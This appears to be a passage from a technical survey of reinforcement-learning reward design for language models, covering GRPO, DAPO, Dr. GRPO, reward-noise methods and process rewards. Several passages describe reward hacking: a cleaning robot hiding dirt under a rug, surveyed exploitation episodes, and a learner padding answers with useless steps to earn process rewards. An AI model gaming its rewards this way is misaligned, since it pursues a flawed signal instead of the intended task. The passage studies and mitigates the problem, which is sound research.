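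Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the task's own reward, so it can't help if that reward is wrong. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, rewarded a cleaning robot for the number of cells that a sensor did not register as dirty. The robot could carry each of four pieces of dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and the reward did not distinguish between the two. With potential-based shaping added to this reward, the trained robot covered two pieces and delivered none.

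*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) is a larger but less detailed survey of failures, covering 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms. Both the density of a reward and its alignment with the true goal affected how often agents exploited it. The counts depend on automatic detectors, and about one in five of their alarms was false.

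### Accepting bias and limiting the damage

Many designers knowingly use a biased shaped reward because an agent can't learn from a correct reward it never receives. Results on the larger DoorKey grid support this choice, since the rewards that made the task learnable were not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) adds that methods with such a guarantee tend to perform poorly in practice. It proposes training with the designer's hints under the constraint that the policy improves, and reports good results even when non-experts wrote the hints.

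A designer can also fade the shaping out. Knox and colleagues discuss this for crashes, where a realistic penalty could teach an untrained car never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, but they report no experiment. The earlier tests of HuRL, which fades out its heuristic, are better evidence that the approach can work. Fading corrects the final objective, but the policy still has to unlearn what it learned before. On the line, an agent going back and forth beside the goal needs only one more step forward to discover that finishing now gives a higher return, but an agent that has settled far from the goal, with little randomness left in its policy, may never discover this.

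Constraints set a limit on unwanted behaviour, so the designer doesn't have to balance every term in the reward. Roy develops this approach and tests it in two simulated environments. Osei's version subtracts a fixed amount each time the robot covers dirt or ends a trial still carrying some, which makes it another penalty rather than a limit. With this penalty, the robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces, but by Osei's count it also picked up a third piece and never delivered it, which the penalty was meant to prevent. This robot also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of the penalty alone. Osei tested one layout, and the method requires the designer to know the exploits in advance.

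Limiting the bonus is simpler. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which trains language models, caps a bonus for varied answers and gives it only when the answer is correct. Its shaping preserves the optimal policies, but it uses these limits because the model might still pursue the bonus during training. Giving a bonus only once per trial also stops loops, although Wang and colleagues point out that it can still change which behaviour is best.

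*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one, so the policy gains less by exploiting a flaw in any single reward.

Some checks need no training. Osei wrote one policy that hides dirt and one that delivers it, ran both on 20 layouts, and found that the sensor's reward was almost the same for both. A designer can also compare a reward's ranking of trajectories with an expert's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) expressed this comparison as a numerical score and tested it with 11 practitioners on the hunger-and-thirst task. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), used the simulated spacecraft task Lunar Lander, with one expert judging 148 pairs of video clips.

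The most direct safeguard during training is to evaluate the policy on the true task and keep the version that does best. Wang and colleagues automated part of this with a rule that raised a warning when the shaped reward was high but the success rate was below 20%. The rule gave false alarms in some environments and was unsuitable for robots that run, because their tasks have no clear point of success.

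Exploitation is much harder to detect when nobody can measure the true reward. Pan and colleagues tried to recognise bad policies by how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The detectors achieved between 45% and 89% across five tasks, and every reported detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

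## Sparse and uniform rewards in language-model training

Developers now use policy gradients to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a whole answer is one trial. In the simplest case, the model gets a single reward at the end, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adding a token to a text is deterministic, so unless the model uses outside tools, its own random choices are the only source of noise. The earlier task with ten choices in a row had the same structure, but an answer can contain thousands of choices, and many different answers can be right.

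### Scoring answers against each other

A critic is expensive at this scale. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, note that it doubles the size of the system and is hard to train accurately. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024, instead takes its baseline from other answers to the same question. The model writes a group of G answers, and a program marks each one. GRPO then computes an advantage for answer i,

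Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

and multiplies the score of every token in that answer by it. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a right answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. The learner averages the results over many questions and, as in PPO, limits how far one update can change a token's probability.

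The group mean includes the answer's own reward. A *leave-one-out* baseline averages only the other answers, so a right answer in this group gets 1 − 1/7 = 0.857 before any division, instead of 0.75. Murphy shows that the two versions always differ by a factor of G/(G − 1), so they have the same SNR when the group size is fixed.

The minimum-variance baseline gives longer answers more weight, because the squared length of an answer's score grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. If half the answers are right and the wrong ones are twice as long, this baseline is 1/3, while the mean is 1/2. Using the mean instead increases the variance by only about an eighth. Weighting also can't help when all the rewards in a group are equal, because the weighted average is then equal to that shared reward.

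### When every answer gets the same reward

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the gradient. When each answer is right with probability p, the share of groups that do contribute is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Probability of a right answer | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
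| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 15% | 47% |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. By the formula, 44% of groups would be uniform at G = 8 and 17% at G = 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded answers gave 43%. The model had failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded on every attempt on 7.2%.

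Larger groups help less than they appear to in the table, because they don't find right answers any faster. At p = 0.01, one group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing a right answer, and so do eight groups of eight taken together. The larger group only recovers the small loss from the factor (G − 1)/G.

Sampling more answers for the questions that need them uses the same budget more efficiently. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates this with two questions, sampling four answers for the easier one and twelve for the harder one instead of eight for each. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) also allocates answers unevenly, and derives that the GRPO gradient is largest where the rewards within a group vary most.

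### Discarding uniform groups

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards uniform groups and keeps sampling new questions until the batch is full. The paper argues that uniform groups shrink the gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. The shrinking is only a change of scale, but the sensitivity to noise is a real problem, because a batch of 512 questions in which a third of the groups are uniform contains only as much information as about 340 questions. The gain comes from the new groups, not from discarding the uniform ones, so the method works like increasing the batch size as fewer questions remain informative.

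The experiments trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on batches of 512 questions, with 16 answers per question. The score is the average accuracy over 32 attempts at the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

| Method, with each change added to those above | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
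| Penalise answers gradually near the length limit | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally, whatever the answer's length | 42 |
| Discard uniform groups and sample again | 50 |

Resampling brought the largest single gain. The size of that gain may depend on the changes made before it, and the table has only one score per setting. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that sampling more answers takes extra computation. In *DAPO*'s experiment, total training time hardly changed, because the longest answers largely determine how long each step takes and the model needed fewer steps.

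The two changes for long answers address a faulty reward. The default reward treated an answer that reached the length limit as a failure, even if its reasoning was sound. The gradual penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480. It is a shaping term intended to change the objective, since a correct answer near the limit now earns less than a shorter correct one.

### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

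Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected to two divisions in GRPO. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. Dividing by the number of tokens in each answer lets the model reduce the penalty per token for a wrong answer by writing more. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 tokens gets. Their version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions.

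Bay and Yearick worked out exactly what the first division does. Let k of the G answers be right, and let s̄₊ and s̄₋ be the average scores of the right and the wrong answers. The update from one question is

GRPO: σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Dr. GRPO: σ² (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table gives the factors for G = 8.

| Right answers | GRPO advantage of a right answer | Update factor, GRPO | Update factor, Dr. GRPO |
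|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

For the same difference in average scores, GRPO's whole update is largest when a group is evenly split. Dividing by σ weakens this emphasis on split groups relative to Dr. GRPO but doesn't reverse it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes GRPO as giving its strongest emphasis to questions that are almost decided. That is true of the single odd answer in a group, which has a large advantage, but not of the whole update.

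The division also changes the objective. With large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the average of p over the questions, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Under GRPO, a small improvement on a question that the model solves 5% of the time therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one it solves 50% of the time. On Big-Math, questions with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would supply 24.7% of GRPO's gradient and 13.9% of Dr. GRPO's. In a simulation with G = 8, these shares are closer, at 17.0% for GRPO and 14.3% for Dr. GRPO, because so many of the groups for these questions are uniform.

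The simulation had 6,000 artificial questions, each with its own single parameter, and ran for 150 training steps. The average success rate on the hardest quarter of the questions reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. This comparison may overstate GRPO's advantage. Since σ is never above ½, dividing by it at least doubles every update, which helps when the steps are otherwise too small. Also, because the questions share no parameters, progress on one can't lower the success rate on another.

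Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems and found that Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. This supports their point about answer length, but the experiment removed both divisions together, so it doesn't show the effect of removing each one alone.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) objects that once uniform groups are discarded, the advantages in the remaining groups are wrong on average, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct them. When the chance of a correct answer is p = 0.01, the true advantage of a wrong answer is −0.01, but in a mixed group of eight it is −0.125 or lower. The zeros from uniform groups offset this error exactly, so the average over all groups still points in the right direction. They no longer do so if the learner keeps redrawing answers to the same question until it gets a mixed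 group, because a question with p = 0.01 then counts about 13 times as much as it should. Sampling new questions instead, as *DAPO* does, avoids most of this distortion.

### Adding random noise to the reward

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes the rewards in uniform groups differ by adding an independent random number with mean zero to every reward before GRPO compares the answers. In the main experiments, the added noise had a standard deviation of about 0.03.

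The noise carries no information about the answers. Timor and colleagues' result on noisy rewards implies that in plain REINFORCE it doesn't change the average gradient and can only add variance, and ReDit's own analysis supports this. With GRPO the added variance can be large. In a uniform group, the rewards differ only by the noise, and dividing by their standard deviation makes the advantages typically about 1 in size, however small the noise was. A group that would have contributed nothing to the gradient now contributes a random term about as large as an informative group's. In a group with two right answers out of eight, the same noise has little effect because the rewards already have a standard deviation of 0.43.

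Yet the reported accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 89.07% to 90.76% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 48.01% to 52.55% on the harder MATH set. ReDit took about 1,000 training steps to reach the accuracy that ordinary training reached in 9,000. Noise ten times as strong reduced performance. Adding noise to the continuous scores of a learned reward model had no visible effect.

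Wei and colleagues explain the gains by citing a theorem in which Razin and others proved that training is slow when rewards vary too little. But that theorem concerns a reward that is consistently higher for some answers than for others. Fresh noise gives every answer the same expected bonus, so it doesn't create consistent differences between answers.

A more plausible explanation is that random updates keep the model varied, or move it off a plateau where the ordinary gradient is close to zero. Enlarged noise in uniform groups can't fully explain the gains, because ReDit also raised Dr. GRPO's accuracy on GSM8K from 86.13% to 87.69%, and Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Gains on Qwen models are also hard to interpret, since earlier work had found that even random rewards can improve them. Wei and colleagues therefore included Llama and Mistral models, and reported gains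 there too. The main tables have no error ranges, and no experiment compares adding the noise only to uniform groups with adding it only to mixed groups, which would show where the benefit comes from.

Other experiments test how much noise training can tolerate. If a checker reverses each verdict independently with probability 0.2, the expected difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but the average gradient keeps its direction. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write code with such errors in the rewards. Its average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from error-free training at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, although the confidence intervals include larger losses. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026)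 argues that independent random errors are the wrong model because real checkers usually follow fixed rules. A checker that always rejects a certain form of correct answer changes the average gradient, which more samples won't correct.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Many tasks have no automatic checker, so developers train a reward model on people's preferences and usually judge it by how often it ranks pairs of answers correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that ranking answers correctly is not enough.

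Suppose a language model almost always writes one of two answers, with true merits of 0 and 0.5, and very rarely writes a third with a merit of 1. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 1 ranks them correctly. But the two likely answers get almost the same score, so the expected reward hardly changes when the language model shifts from one to the other, and the third answer is too rare to have much influence. A reward model that scores them 0, 1 and 0 fails to identify the best answer, but training with it quickly makes the language model favor the second answer over the first.

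In general, the time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit that is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward's variance over the answers the model is likely to write. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the limit is ten times higher. Because the variance depends on the model's likely answers, the same reward model can work well for training one language model and poorly for another. Razin and colleagues also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. That proof assumes a separate parameter for every possible answer.

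The theory assumes exact gradients, so the slowness comes from a weak signal rather than sampling noise. In the special case of a 0-or-1 reward, where p is the probability of a correct answer, the variance is p(1 − p). This is small when p is near 0 or 1, which is also when groups of answers with identical rewards are common. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would enlarge the gap between rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, but it would equally enlarge any error of that size in the reward model, and it can't make a rare answer appear more often. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a reward model with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

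### Long answers with few decisions

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that only a small fraction of the tokens carry useful signal. The rest only add noise, as the apples did in the task with the key.

Pernot and Retault analysed this for *agents*, models that act over many turns, such as a program that repairs software. Most turns are routine, like choosing between two equivalent ways to run a test. They call the fraction of turns that affect the outcome the *decision density*, ρ. With a perfect critic, routine turns get an advantage of exactly zero. With one advantage for the whole trial, their contributions cancel only on average. If the number of important decisions stays fixed while routine turns are added, the variance grows in proportion to the length of the trial, so the critic's lead in SNR grows like 1/ρ. (Pernot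 and Retault use the ratio without squaring, which gives 1/√ρ.)

In an artificial maze with a small neural network, the squared SNR was about 5 times as high with a critic as without one when every turn mattered, and about 300 times as high when one turn in 51 mattered. Training sped up much less. The learner with a critic needed about the same number of steps as the one without in the first case, and half as many in the second. These step counts exclude the extra trials used to estimate the critic's values. The theory also predicts that the advantage stops growing once the variance of the critic's errors exceeds ρ. Nobody has measured ρ for real language-model agents.

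Other analyses look different but agree. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) derives an SNR for GRPO that is proportional to

G T ‖Δ‖²

where T is the number of tokens and Δ is the difference between the average score per token in right and wrong answers. If every token matters equally, Δ stays the same as answers get longer and the SNR rises. If only a fixed number of tokens matter, Δ shrinks like 1/T and the SNR falls like 1/T. *Option-GRPO* (2026) reaches the second result for long computer programs, and proposes assigning credit to a few larger decisions instead of to every token.

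Few papers measure the gradient's SNR directly. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) estimated it from eight answers per question for GRPO and for a method that also rewards a model's intermediate internal computations. The second method had a higher SNR on two sets of competition problems, AIME24 and BeyondAIME, but a lower one on MATH-500 and GSM8K, so finer-grained credit doesn't always raise the SNR.

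### Rewards for progress

A *process reward* scores each step of an answer as well as the result. Early versions often scored a step by how likely the model was to succeed after it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rewarding Progress* that such automatic rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%, and argue that the reward should measure how much the step changes the probability of success.

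The old design, which rewards each step with a strong model's success rate from that point, is easy to exploit. Suppose the strong model would solve the problem 90% of the time from the current point. If the learner restates the question, that rate stays at 90%, so the useless step earns 0.9 and ten such steps earn 9. Rewarding the change in success rate gives each of these steps zero.

Setlur and colleagues measure the change with a second model, the *prover* μ. In text generation each step leads to exactly one next state, so the progress of a step is V^μ(next state) − V^μ(present state), which has the form of potential-based shaping without a discount. Adding up all later progress would only give a second copy of the final reward minus a baseline, so the learner instead credits each step with

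Q(s, a) + α × (progress of this step alone)

where α sets the weight of the progress reward. This is shaping with a short horizon, so the invariance theorem doesn't protect it, but each step gets an immediate signal.

Using the learner itself as the prover doesn't change the direction of the average gradient, but it could reduce noise, since the same kind of credit greatly reduced noise in the task with ten choices. Setlur and colleagues see no benefit in using the learner as the prover because they consider the average direction and not the noise.

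A separate prover has to be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a good step raises the learner's chance of success from 2% to 10%. A prover that gets four attempts and succeeds if any of them is right goes from 8% to 34%, which makes the step's value much clearer. With 100 attempts, it goes from 87% to nearly 100%, so the difference shrinks again, and it disappears if the prover always succeeds.

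In experiments with Gemma 2 models, reinforcement learning was five to six times as sample-efficient with the progress rewards as with outcome rewards, and accuracy was more than 6% higher. The trained models also solved hard problems that the original model had missed even after a very large number of attempts, so better exploration probably explains part of the gain.

Later methods apply the idea to agents. *PGPO* (2026) uses a potential to turn one final reward into credit for individual steps. *CIGPO* (2026) trains a model that reads evidence over several turns, rewarding it for the information it gains at each turn. Like ReDit, this makes the rewards in a group differ, but the differences depend on what the model did. On the question-answering test HotpotQA, *CIGPO* raised the score of a model with about 3 billion parameters from 0.252 to 0.518, where 1 is perfect.

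When a critic assigns credit, sparse rewards can work better than dense ones. *VETTA* (2026) trains one critic to estimate the value of both whole turns and single tokens. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded in 84.9% of attempts with sparse rewards and 80.7% with dense ones.
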